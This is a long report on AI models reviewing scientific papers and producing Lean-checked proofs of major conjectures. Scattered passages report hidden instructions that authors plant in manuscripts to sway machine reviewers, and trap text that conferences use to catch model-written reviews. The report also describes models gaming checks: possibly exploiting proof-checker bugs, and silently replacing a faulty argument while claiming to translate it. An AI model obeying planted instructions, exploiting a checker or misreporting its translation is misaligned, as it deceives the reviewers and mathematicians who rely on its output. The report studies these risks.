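The raters also wrote comments, 260 of which described a weakness of the models. The most common complaint was that a model lacked knowledge of the field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper from CERN for leaving out details that an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. The rater agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN keeps them internally and nobody expects authors to publish them. An outsider might see this as a valid criticism of the field, but one paper's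 authors could do little about it.

Models also often complained that something was missing when it was in the paper, which is more clearly an error. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution in China for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave an equation for it. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to models losing track of material when they read many long files.

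The models did best at tedious work, such as checking statistical assumptions. GPT-5.2 compared one paper's equations with its code and found that readers couldn't tell which of two methods the authors had used. The rater was impressed and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long.

#### Newer models

Kim and colleagues then used a language model as the rater so they could test newer reviewers without another 469 hours of work. Of GPT-5.4's criticisms, 93.8% met all three standards, but it raised only 26.6% of the good points that human referees had made. Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39.0% of those points, and 71.5% of its criticisms met the standards. It did no better overall than the older Opus 4.5.

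King and Worthington (2026) report a much stronger result for Claude Opus 4.8 in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They compared its reviews with 134 human reviews from a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on faculty members' drafts. GPT-5.5 judged which review of each paper was better, and former journal editors judged a sample. The machine reviews were rated better on every criterion. They made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources.

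This conflicts with the earlier finding that models are wrong more often than the best human referees. The newer model may explain the difference, but the studies also used different papers and judges. GPT-5.5 compared the reviews topic by topic, which probably favors reviewers that comment on everything. King and Worthington also cite two recent studies with conflicting results. In one, human reviewers of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews were machine-written, preferred the machines' reviews on five of seven criteria.

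A good machine reviewer now seems to write more useful criticisms than a poor human referee, and sometimes more useful ones than a good referee. It doesn't follow that editors who receive these criticisms choose better papers. King and Worthington did not even measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers, which would be easier to establish.

### Advising a human reviewer

A model can also comment on a review that a person has written. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial of this at ICLR 2025. A system checked submitted reviews for vague comments, apparent misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional language. It then sent suggestions that only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, which played no part in decisions about papers.

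The system, which used Claude Sonnet 3.5, commented on more than 20,000 reviews, and according to Chen and colleagues, reviewers revised about a quarter of them. The revised reviews were clearer and more informative, and reviewers and authors discussed the papers more. Because the organisers chose at random who would receive suggestions, these results are better evidence of an effect than a satisfaction survey would be. But the system mostly improved how reviewers expressed their criticisms, and a clear criticism can still be wrong. If a reviewer writes that "the experiments are weak", asking for details helps the author only if the reviewer can identify specific weaknesses.

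Chen and colleagues surveyed 51 reviewers who had received the suggestions and interviewed nine of them. On a seven-point scale, the average rating for relevance was 4.51, slightly above neutral. Ratings for usefulness and for improving the reviewer's performance were not reliably different from neutral. Forty of the 51 said they had intended to revise their review, and 29 (57%) said they had done so. That is more than double the rate in the trial, so the respondents were probably unusually interested in the tool. More than half of them were undergraduates or had a master's degree as their highest level of study, and experienced reviewers were less likely to revise.

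Most of the changes reviewers described were additions and clarifications. One reported "some language changes, but not my decisions", and others dismissed the suggestions as redundant. On average, reviewers did not report feeling less accountable for their reviews. With this kind of help, reviewers still make the judgement, but they must also have read the paper, so it does little to reduce their work.

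### Helping authors before submission

Authors can ask for a machine review of their own paper without affecting anyone else. They aren't revealing a stranger's unpublished work, and they can quickly dismiss a mistaken criticism. Most of the authors surveyed in the trials of Google's tool found it helpful. Wu (2026), in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, reports that 87.3% of participants said it had made their papers clearer.

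Authors' satisfaction doesn't show whether a tool raises the same points as referees. Wu tested this on 20 papers about computer architecture, the design of processors and memory, for which he had the human reviews. His tool, which ran on Claude models, assigned each paper to about ten simulated reviewers with different interests. Each made five to ten comments, and the tool grouped similar comments and ranked them by how many reviewers raised them and how serious they seemed. The simulated reviewers covered a significant fraction of the human reviewers' concerns and also raised others.

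Without the grouping, an author would have to read 50 to 100 comments. But when all the simulated reviewers come from the same family of models, ranking by agreement may put a shared mistake near the top. It may also put the most valuable comment near the bottom, if only one reviewer made it.

Machine reviews before submission could reduce referees' work if authors fix mistakes that referees would otherwise have to find. But the reviews might also encourage authors to submit papers they would have abandoned. The trials surveyed the authors who used the tools, so they can't show which effect is larger.

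### Reviews that nobody declared

Some reviewers use language models without telling anyone. In November 2025, the computer scientist Graham Neubig suspected that a language model had written a review of his ICLR paper, and offered a reward to anyone who would scan all the conference's reviews. Pangram Labs, which makes the Pangram detector, scanned 75,800 reviews and concluded that models had written 21% of them entirely, according to 24 Chasa's *Скандал в света на ИИ*, a Bulgarian newspaper article that relays a report from *Nature*.

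That is about 15,900 reviews, and nobody knows for certain who wrote each one. The estimate depends on how often the detector is right. If it catches a share s of machine-written reviews and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, the true share of machine-written reviews is

(0.21 − f) / (s − f)

If the detector catches 90% of machine-written reviews and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, the true share of machine-written reviews is 22%. That share falls to 19% if the detector wrongly flags 5% of human reviews, and to 14% if it wrongly flags 10%. The estimate would therefore be roughly right unless the detector often flagged human reviews. Because the company has a commercial interest in the detector's reputation, an independent test on reviews of known origin would make the figure more convincing.

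It is also unclear what the reviewers used language models for. A detector could flag the report of a reviewer who read the paper carefully, took notes in Chinese and asked a model to turn them into an English report. It could miss a report by someone who let a model judge the paper and then reworded the output to avoid detection. The 21% is an estimate of how many reviews contain text written by a model, and the share that rely on a model's judgement could be higher or lower.

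Earlier estimates were only slightly lower. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) cites an estimate that models had substantially modified up to 17% of reviews at leading machine-learning conferences. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024 involved a model. The three estimates are poor evidence of a trend because they use different methods and definitions.

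Undeclared use matters partly because it may change decisions. The study of ICLR 2024 found that borderline papers were more likely to be accepted if they had a machine-assisted review, and an analyst at Pangram Labs said that machine-written reviews tend to give higher scores. Both findings are correlations, but they give committees a good reason to find out which reviews a machine wrote.

### What the rules allow in 2026

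Venues have different rules on how reviewers may use language models. Wu points out that even ISCA and ASPLOS, both computer architecture conferences, have opposite rules. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, an essay critical of conference reviewing, quotes the two policies at ICML. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) describes the rule at NeurIPS.

| Venue | What reviewers may do with a language model |
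|---|---|
| ISCA 2026 | Nothing |
| ASPLOS 2026 | Use one, if they disclose it |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Use a chatbot for background research, but not upload the paper to it |
| ICML 2026, Policy A | Nothing |
| ICML 2026, Policy B | Give the paper to a model that protects privacy, but not let the model assess the paper or write the review |

The NeurIPS ban on uploading papers protects the confidentiality of unpublished work and is not a judgement on whether machines review well. AAAI addressed the same concern by arranging for OpenAI not to keep the papers. The strictest rule came a year earlier from CVPR, a computer vision conference. According to Chen and colleagues, CVPR banned models even for translating reviews and warned that reviewers who broke the rule could have their own papers rejected.

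ICML's organisers used its two policies to run an experiment. Reviewers could choose a policy or say they had no preference, and the organisers assigned policies at random for a subset of papers and reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the policy had almost no effect on scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer.

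This doesn't show that using a model makes no difference, because many reviewers ignored the rules. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted a use that it prohibited. Some reviewers who were allowed to use a model presumably never did. Model use therefore differed less between the two groups than the rules did, and the experiment measured the effect of the rules rather than the effect of using a model. The survey may understate violations if some reviewers were reluctant to admit them.

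#### Catching people who break the rules

ICML's organisers hid marks in the papers so that a model given the file would leave recognisable phrases in its review. They flagged about 800 reviews written under Policy A, checked each by hand and rejected about 500 papers submitted by the reviewers responsible. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that they caught about 2% of authors. That number is a minimum, because the marks would miss anyone who rewrote the model's text or described the paper to a model without uploading it.

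The reviewers had agreed to the rule, so their punishment is easier to defend than that of their co-authors, who may have lost a paper because of a review they never saw. The essay's author objects more broadly, and thinks that the process is already meaningless because the conference will accept a fairly random fifth to a quarter of papers regardless, and that checking 800 reviews by hand is a poor use of people's time. This overstates the randomness, since committees at a similar conference agreed more often than chance would predict.

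NeurIPS used similar marks in 2026, but reviewers could mistake them for an author's attempt to influence a machine reviewer. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, initially rejected a paper for this reason after finding hidden text in it, then changed his mind when he saw the same text in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who asked not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who didn't ask could have penalised an innocent author. The Scientist quotes a LinkedIn post in which Auer objected that such traps treat reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, called the traps "viable and feasible".

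### Three reviewers, or one reviewer three times

Editors ask for several reports partly because one referee may notice what another has missed. Suppose each of three referees has a 40% chance of missing a particular flaw. If they miss it independently, the chance that all three do is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. Three copies of one model that also misses 40% of flaws may all miss the same ones, in which case the chance that all three miss a given flaw is still 40%.

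Most groups of reviewers fall between these extremes. In a simple model, three reviewers behave like copies of each other with probability c and independently the rest of the time. If each misses a share m of flaws, the chance that all three miss one is

cm + (1 − c)m³

In this model, c is also the correlation between any two reviewers' misses. Zubeldia and colleagues tested whether different machine reviewers caught the same planted errors in astrophysics papers, and found correlations from 0.2 to 0.54. With m = 0.4, three reviewers would all miss a flaw 13% of the time if the correlation were 0.2, and 25% of the time if it were 0.54. Copies of a single model would probably do worse, though their reviews would still differ because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

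The choice of machines matters as well as the number. Two of the best systems in the astrophysics test, Skepthical and a version of Anthropic's Claude Code, were almost uncorrelated on errors in citations and numbers (about 0.04), so an editor who used both would gain nearly as much as from two independent reviewers of those errors.

Kim and colleagues found a similar contrast between people and machines. They paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another reviewer of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs when both reviewers were machines, compared with 3% when both were human. Part of this gap arises because the human reviews were about twice as long, and longer reviews lower the percentage of matching pairs. If two reviewers list five points each and share one, 1 pair in 25 matches. If they list ten each and share the same proportion,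 only 2 pairs in 100 match. Length can therefore explain a twofold difference, but the observed difference was sevenfold.

Replacing one person on a panel with a machine would reduce variety only slightly, since one machine reviewer made on average 27.1% of the points in a human review, and another human made 25.8%. Replacing all three people would reduce it much more. Together, the three models commented on 83.0% of the parts of a paper that the human referees commented on, but made only 46.3% of the same criticisms.

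Human referees aren't fully independent either. If everyone in a field has learned the same faulty method, all three referees may approve it, so the true chance of missing the flaw is higher than 6.4%. But referees at least have different training and interests. If thousands of editors relied on one model, its blind spots would affect all their journals at once.

### Papers that please the reviewer

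A more common objection is that authors can influence a machine reviewer without improving their research. Wang and colleagues describe controlled studies in which changing a paper's wording or presentation, but not its evidence, altered machine reviewers' judgements. Some authors have also tried to cheat by hiding instructions to machine reviewers in public manuscripts.

Changes in wording are harder to classify. If an author rewrites a confusing paragraph and the score goes up, the reason may be that the paper is now easier to understand. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that such an increase does not by itself prove manipulation or show that a conference would have decided differently. Polished writing impresses human referees too, but an author can try a hundred versions of a paper on a model before submitting it, and wording that works on one paper may work on thousands.

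To make this harder, Biswas and colleagues kept their instructions to the model secret. A report without a score also gives authors less to aim for.

Authors could also tune their papers honestly, by running a machine reviewer on each draft and correcting whatever it criticises. Where the criticisms are right, the papers improve. But if the venue uses the same model, its report is much less useful as an independent check, because the remaining flaws are those the model tends to miss, and a clean report would mainly show that the author had used the model first. Using a different model would help if it tends to miss different flaws. Wang and colleagues note that researchers have less direct evidence of how authors adapt once venues introduce new rules, so the size of this problem is still uncertain.

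#### Do models prefer their own kind of writing?

Machine reviewers may also favour machine-written papers when nobody is trying to influence them. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), reviewers based on several models gave higher scores to machine-written papers than to human-written ones. The researchers then showed people 15 pairs of papers on the same topics, choosing pairs in which the machine-written paper had the largest advantage. People judged the human-written paper better in 56.7% of cases and the machine-written one better in 33.3%.

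This is good evidence that the models' preference can be wrong, but not of how often it is, because it comes from only the 15 most extreme pairs. Machine-written papers also differ from human ones in more than style, so the models might have been responding to the structure of the papers or the kind of claim they made. A better test would keep the research the same and change only the prose. King and Worthington did this for reviews, rewriting the human ones in the machine's style so that the judge could not reward familiar phrasing.

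*Justice in Judgment* lists studies in which models favoured well-known authors and elite institutions. A venue can remove much of this bias by hiding the authors' names, as AAAI did. A preference for machine-written prose would be harder to eliminate, because a venue can't remove the signs of machine writing without rewriting the paper. Such a preference would also reinforce itself, because authors who noticed it would have another reason to let a model write their papers.

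### Who answers for the judgement

People who want machine reviews added to human ones can argue that human referees miss a lot. If machine reports cost less than a dollar each and found one serious error in every twenty papers, they would be worth having even if most of their other comments were trivial. In the AAAI survey, 61.5% of respondents expected machine reviews to be useful in future and 14.5% did not. Kim and colleagues also favour using machines alongside people, because a quarter of the machines' criticisms had not been made by any human referee, and 81.8% of those were correct.

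Others think the added layer would slowly replace the judgement it is meant to support. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, notes that much of the reviewing falls to graduate students and other early-career researchers, who are unpaid for it and already overworked, and so may be tempted to automate it. Some respondents at AAAI objected on principle, saying that machine reviews undermine the trust and human effort that give peer review its value. Others worried that reviewers would lose their skill if they relied on machine reviews.

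Only 13.8% of the AAAI committee members who answered the survey said that the machine's report had changed their view of a paper. That could mean that they kept thinking for themselves or that the reports added little, and the results fit both explanations. The survey also covered a single round, in which every paper still had human reviewers who knew that the machine's report came without a recommendation. Reviewers might rely on the reports much more after several years, especially when they are tired.

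Responsibility is the harder part of the disagreement. To punish reviewers who broke its rules, ICML rejected their papers, but a model has no papers to reject and no reputation to protect. Human referees can also explain their reports, and an editor can stop inviting referees who were careless. Supporters of machine reviews reply that editors have always been responsible for the decision, whoever advised them. That is a good reply if the editor can check the advice, but editors often ask for a report on an unfamiliar subject because nobody in the office could have written it.

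## What a proof checker settles about machine-made mathematics

Mathematicians can sometimes avoid this problem. If an author writes a proof in a sufficiently strict language, a program called a proof checker can check every step, so the editor doesn't need an expert to confirm that the argument is valid. The best-known proof checker is Lean. In 2026 language models produced proofs of several famous conjectures. Lean has accepted some of these proofs, but others are still unchecked.

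### Is checking cheaper than producing?

Many hopes for machine-made research depend on the claim that checking a result takes less work than producing it. This is clearly true of some arithmetic problems. Someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 could divide it by each prime number in turn, and would succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. If all research were like this, a large number of machine-made papers would do little harm, because readers could quickly throw out the bad ones.

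Establishing that a finished piece of work is valid takes time and expertise. The hip trial requires a lot of both, since a replication needs as many patients as the original. Formal proof is the best case for the claim, because checking it requires no new data and no judgement. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude from 6 October to 16 November 2026 to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Two programs then checked the proof, one in about 28 minutes and the other in about 3, so finding the proof took more than 2,000 times as long as the slower check.

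A check takes this little effort only after someone has written the proof in a formal language, and until recently that took a great deal of work. The mathematician Floris van Doorn says in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising one page of a textbook took days or weeks, even when the computer already had all the definitions. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians have known to be true since the 1990s. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of copies of Claude finished the formalisation in 11 days.

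The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of Lean. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) explains the de Bruijn factor, which is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version. The two papers that completed the original proof fill about 130 pages, or roughly 5,000 lines, which gives a factor of about 2,500. That exaggerates the difference, because the papers cite many earlier results that the Lean code has to prove in full, but the code is still too long for most people to want to read.

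### A theorem in two lines

In Lean, the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even could look like this:

```
theorem even_sum (k m : Nat) : 2 * k + 2 * m = 2 * (k + m) := by
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line contains a name, two variables and the statement. "Nat" stands for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and an even number is twice one of them. The second line is the proof, in which Lean rewrites the right-hand side using a rule from its library, a(b + c) = ab + ac, which makes the two sides identical.

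Lean expands this instruction into a complete list of elementary steps and passes them to its kernel, a small program that accepts a step only if it follows by the rules of logic. The kernel is the part users have to trust. A language model can make any number of mistakes while searching for a proof, because the kernel rejects any wrong step. If the author had typed 2 * (k + m) + 1 on the right-hand side, no proof would have worked.

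An author could try to cheat by writing "sorry", a placeholder that lets Lean continue past a missing proof, or by adding the conclusion as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Both are easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the main theorems in the Riemann proof depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

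When the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, people know that each step is valid. They still have to check whether the formal statement matches the claim they care about, whether the result is new and important, and whether anyone understands the proof.

### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is software, so it can have bugs. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which describes a bug that let Lean accept a tiny, invalid proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Bugs matter more when a model writes the proofs, because a program that tries thousands of arguments until one passes might find a flaw in the checker instead of a valid argument.

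The best protection against a bug in a kernel is to use several kernels. Programmers have written independent versions in different languages, and a slide presentation from Lean (2026) invites anyone to build another and submit it to a public site. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Kernels are probably more independent of one another than machine reviewers, which tend to miss some of the same errors.

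Alpöge released the Riemann proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main library of formalised mathematics, issued a joint statement that the proof was correct. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reproduces their statement in full. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file of elementary steps. Several checkers had accepted that file, including two with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. The file contains no program that could interfere with the checkers.

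According to Menow's *Claude face à Riemann*, a few further checks were still running on 22 November, but those that had finished had found no errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved that day. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The listing therefore reflects these rules and is not evidence of doubt about the proof.

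### Proving the right statement

Lean checks the statement an author gives it, which may differ from the one readers have in mind. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 3 − 5 = 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that six natural numbers (0 to 5) satisfy x − 5 = 0, although most readers would expect only 5 to satisfy it.

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which turns one complex number (a number with a real part and an imaginary part) into another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If Mathlib had defined the function incorrectly, Alpöge could have produced 17 million lines of proofs about the wrong function.

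That is very unlikely. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement more than a year before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen an easier version to prove. According to the joint statement, experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formalization carefully. The community also put the formal statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it. Head Topics reports that Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A mistake in the definition would probably make some of those derivations fail.

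After these checks, Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had confirmed the statement. The joint statement contradicts this for the Riemann hypothesis. The claim may still be true of another result from the same day, by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Their 79-page paper depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

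unwire.hk notes that the Lean code also covers a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions, but not the conjectures about wider families. Someone who reads only that Alpöge has proved "the generalised Riemann hypothesis" could easily think the proof covers those conjectures too.

The work of checking formal statements grows with the number of theorems, not the length of their proofs. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to vet one short statement to make use of 17 million lines. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems that its model had wholly or partly solved, out of about 4,000 it attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

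If the 42% refers to problems, there are about 156 sets of statements to check. At half a day each, that would take one expert 78 working days, or several experts a few weeks. Some should be quick to check. The formal statement of the best-known result, which concerns the zeta function, is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function.

### The paper and the code

Even when the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may not be the proof readers see. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can develop infinite values in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof and that it was formally checked in Lean. OpenAI published both a conventional paper and the Lean code.

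Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) begin *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with a simple example of how translating a proof into Lean can hide an error. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1 while the original expression gives 1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof. A user who saw only that Lean accepted the proof might conclude that the faulty one was right.

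A model can revise its Lean code until the checker accepts it. The checker compares the code with the theorem but not with the written proof, so the code can pass even if the model replaced a bad argument in the proof with a good one instead of translating it faithfully.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, one estimate controls the first m derivatives (rates of change) of one quantity using the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest estimate in the Lean code needs the first m + 5, so it assumes more and is weaker. It must be strong enough for the final theorem, since Lean accepted the whole proof, but it doesn't confirm the paper's stronger estimate. Elsewhere, the paper and the code reach different bounds on the effect of pressure by different methods.

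Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is secure, but Lean has checked only the code, which hardly anyone can read, and not the argument that mathematicians can read in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues therefore recommend that the paper go through ordinary peer review.

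They also argue that a faithful translator can't exist in general, because resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do this in every case, yet programmers often prove that a particular program stops. Similarly, the theoretical result rules out a translator that works on every text, but not a faithful translation of this one paper. Their own examples offer some hope. When they pointed ChatGPT to the two passages in the Navier–Stokes paper, it described each mismatch in just over three minutes, although they also had to check both proofs by hand.

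### Proofs that nobody has formalised

The other 58% of OpenAI's October results came without a complete Lean proof, so readers had to judge the papers themselves. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Leech and colleagues call the repairs normal for research at this level. Seventeen is about 2% of 722 papers, but more errors probably remained, because hardly anyone can work through a long proof in four days.

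Some results also depend on each other. Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers is the question of whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. OpenAI's 62-page answer relies on two other unconfirmed papers from the same release. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%.

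Checking these papers may well take longer than producing them. Leech and colleagues report that each result took an average of "3 hours" of computing on OpenAI's ordinary professional service, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000. That comes to about 1,100 hours for 372 problems. Aczel and colleagues assume that an average referee's report takes six hours. At that rate, a single report on each of the 722 papers would take more than 4,300 hours of expert time, and the true figure would be far higher, since one of the papers is 199 pages long. The comparison isn't exact, because the three hours may leave out failed attempts and at least one major result came from a different procedure, but a fast, cheap model can clearly write proofs faster than people can referee them.

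OpenAI could reduce the work of checking by having its model formalise more of the results. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its announcement of an earlier release in August, it said the model had written a Lean proof of every result. People would still have to check the formal statements.

On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a mathematical structure. The company has given the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to check the argument before making it public. After a meeting of mathematicians on 29 October, Hindustan Times reported that the proof had still not been released. The million-dollar problem also requires a proof of a "mass gap", roughly that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero, but the newspaper describes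 OpenAI's claim only as a proof of existence. So outsiders could not yet check the argument or confirm exactly what it was supposed to prove.

### New, important or neither

Lean would verify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same way as a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, so passing the check doesn't show that a result is important. It also doesn't show that the idea is new. OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions in its August release would have cost about $2,000 in total, and initially said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. According to experts quoted by Scientific American, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The proofs may still be valid, but readers would have overestimated the model's contribution.

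People don't necessarily learn new mathematics from a huge formal proof, either. Buzzard compiled Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem himself, and he says we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Experts had understood the original proof for decades.

Leech and colleagues suggest how important the October results were by noting that the results include apparent proofs of 90 of the "top 500" open problems. AI systems compiled that ranking, so it is a proxy for importance, as a citation count is. It is probably good enough to distinguish a famous conjecture from an exercise, but it can't show whether a proof contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

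The importance of a result can also change quickly. In October OpenAI's model proved that the zeta function has no zeros whose real part is above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width. It follows that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most about x^(7/8). If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the difference is at most about x^(1/2). For x = 10^24, the first limit is 10^21 and the second is 10^12, a billion times smaller. Alpöge's proof, less than seven weeks later, therefore made the October theorem obsolete as a statement about primes. The method of the October proof might still help with other problems, but someone has to understand it to find out.

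### Correct before anyone understands it

Once mathematicians know that a result is correct, they still have to digest it, which means understanding it, simplifying it and connecting it to other work. With a traditional proof, much of this happens during checking, because a referee can confirm an argument only by following it, but a proof checker can confirm a proof before anyone has digested it.

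Alpöge has been open about how much he doesn't understand. In his announcement he wrote that he had chosen the approach but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and he warned in a footnote that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work generated more than 250,000 pages. Reading the Lean code at ten seconds a line would take about 48,000 hours, or 24 working years. Alpöge later admitted that the code was "full of garbage" and that he should have tidied it first.

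Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford University, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge. He compared the proof to a book in a library that contains every possible book, and said Alpöge had found the right volume without claiming to have written it in the traditional way. "Now the work on RH can begin," Calegari wrote, according to Hindustan Times.

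Conrad's objection is weaker because Alpöge did not ask colleagues to accept the proof on trust or leave them to find its mistakes. Proof checkers had accepted it within about a day, and keeping it private would have delayed other people's attempts to understand it. Alpöge does leave others with a great deal of work, although he has promised to write the argument out properly.

How much is missing depends on what people want the proof for. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems no longer need the assumption, even if nobody understands the proof. But almost everyone already believed the hypothesis, so confirming it was the less interesting part. "We really wanted to know why it was true," said James Maynard of the University of Oxford, who was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct.

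Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in a March interview quoted by Understanding AI that people prize such problems because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, hoped for such a connection. He says in International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* that a proof people understood would be "something like a Rosetta Stone" between branches of mathematics. The proof may contain such a connection, but nobody can tell yet.

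### What mathematicians want from the companies

Several groups of mathematicians had proposed terms for this kind of work before the autumn. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026) recommended safeguarding mathematicians' intellectual autonomy and building tools that serve academic needs. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, called for action on the problems that AI poses for research. One of its drafters writes in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Columbia News) that the primary goal of mathematics is "to expand human understanding", which implies that the work on a correct proof is unfinished until someone understands it.

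According to The Next Web, the declaration argues that mathematics attracts AI companies because automatic checking gives their models almost unlimited feedback during training. A model can attempt a theorem, have the proof checked and try again without anyone reading the result. This is a plausible reason for companies to release so many checked proofs with so little explanation, since explanation adds nothing to the feedback. Buzzard welcomed the declaration and told the meeting in October that the AI labs were doing only one part of the job.

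The European Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) acknowledges a wide range of views among mathematicians, including within its own committee. In *The Leiden Declaration*, the critic profbachman argues that the declaration defends the culture of mathematics more than its values, and that mathematicians should instead develop new ways to reward human contributions and evaluate machine-made results. The two positions overlap, because to evaluate machine-made results in any new way, mathematicians would have to decide how much credit a proof deserves before anyone has explained it, which is the question the declaration's supporters are raising.

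Others are simply glad to have the answers. An earlier proof by Alpöge constructed an object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. One mathematician told Quanta Magazine that "we all would have died not knowing the answer" if AI had not found it. Abouzaid, another mathematician, said in the same article that formalisation was giving people confidence in the statement but the effort to digest the proof had "just begun".

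### Could a machine do the digesting?

If people have to do all the work of understanding new results, that work will probably become the main bottleneck. Suppose a group of specialists needs three months to understand one result well enough to teach it. The 372 problems in the October release would then occupy 93 groups for a year, and OpenAI could produce another batch long before they finished.

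Machines could take over some of this work. Simplifying a formal proof is a promising task because a model can try a shorter argument and a checker can confirm within minutes whether it works. Alpöge expects most of his proof to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. The model would have to find a different argument, because deleting unused material won't be enough. Claude used 29,500 of the 30,300 intermediate theorems it proved for Fermat's Last Theorem, so removing the rest would shorten the list by less than 3%. The shortest argument also isn't always the easiest to understand.

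Explanation is harder to automate because no program can certify that a reader has understood something. A model can easily write a clear, confident account of a proof, but the Navier–Stokes case shows that the account may not describe the argument that Lean checked. Readers' opinions of whether the account was helpful would be weak evidence, as they were for machine reviewers.

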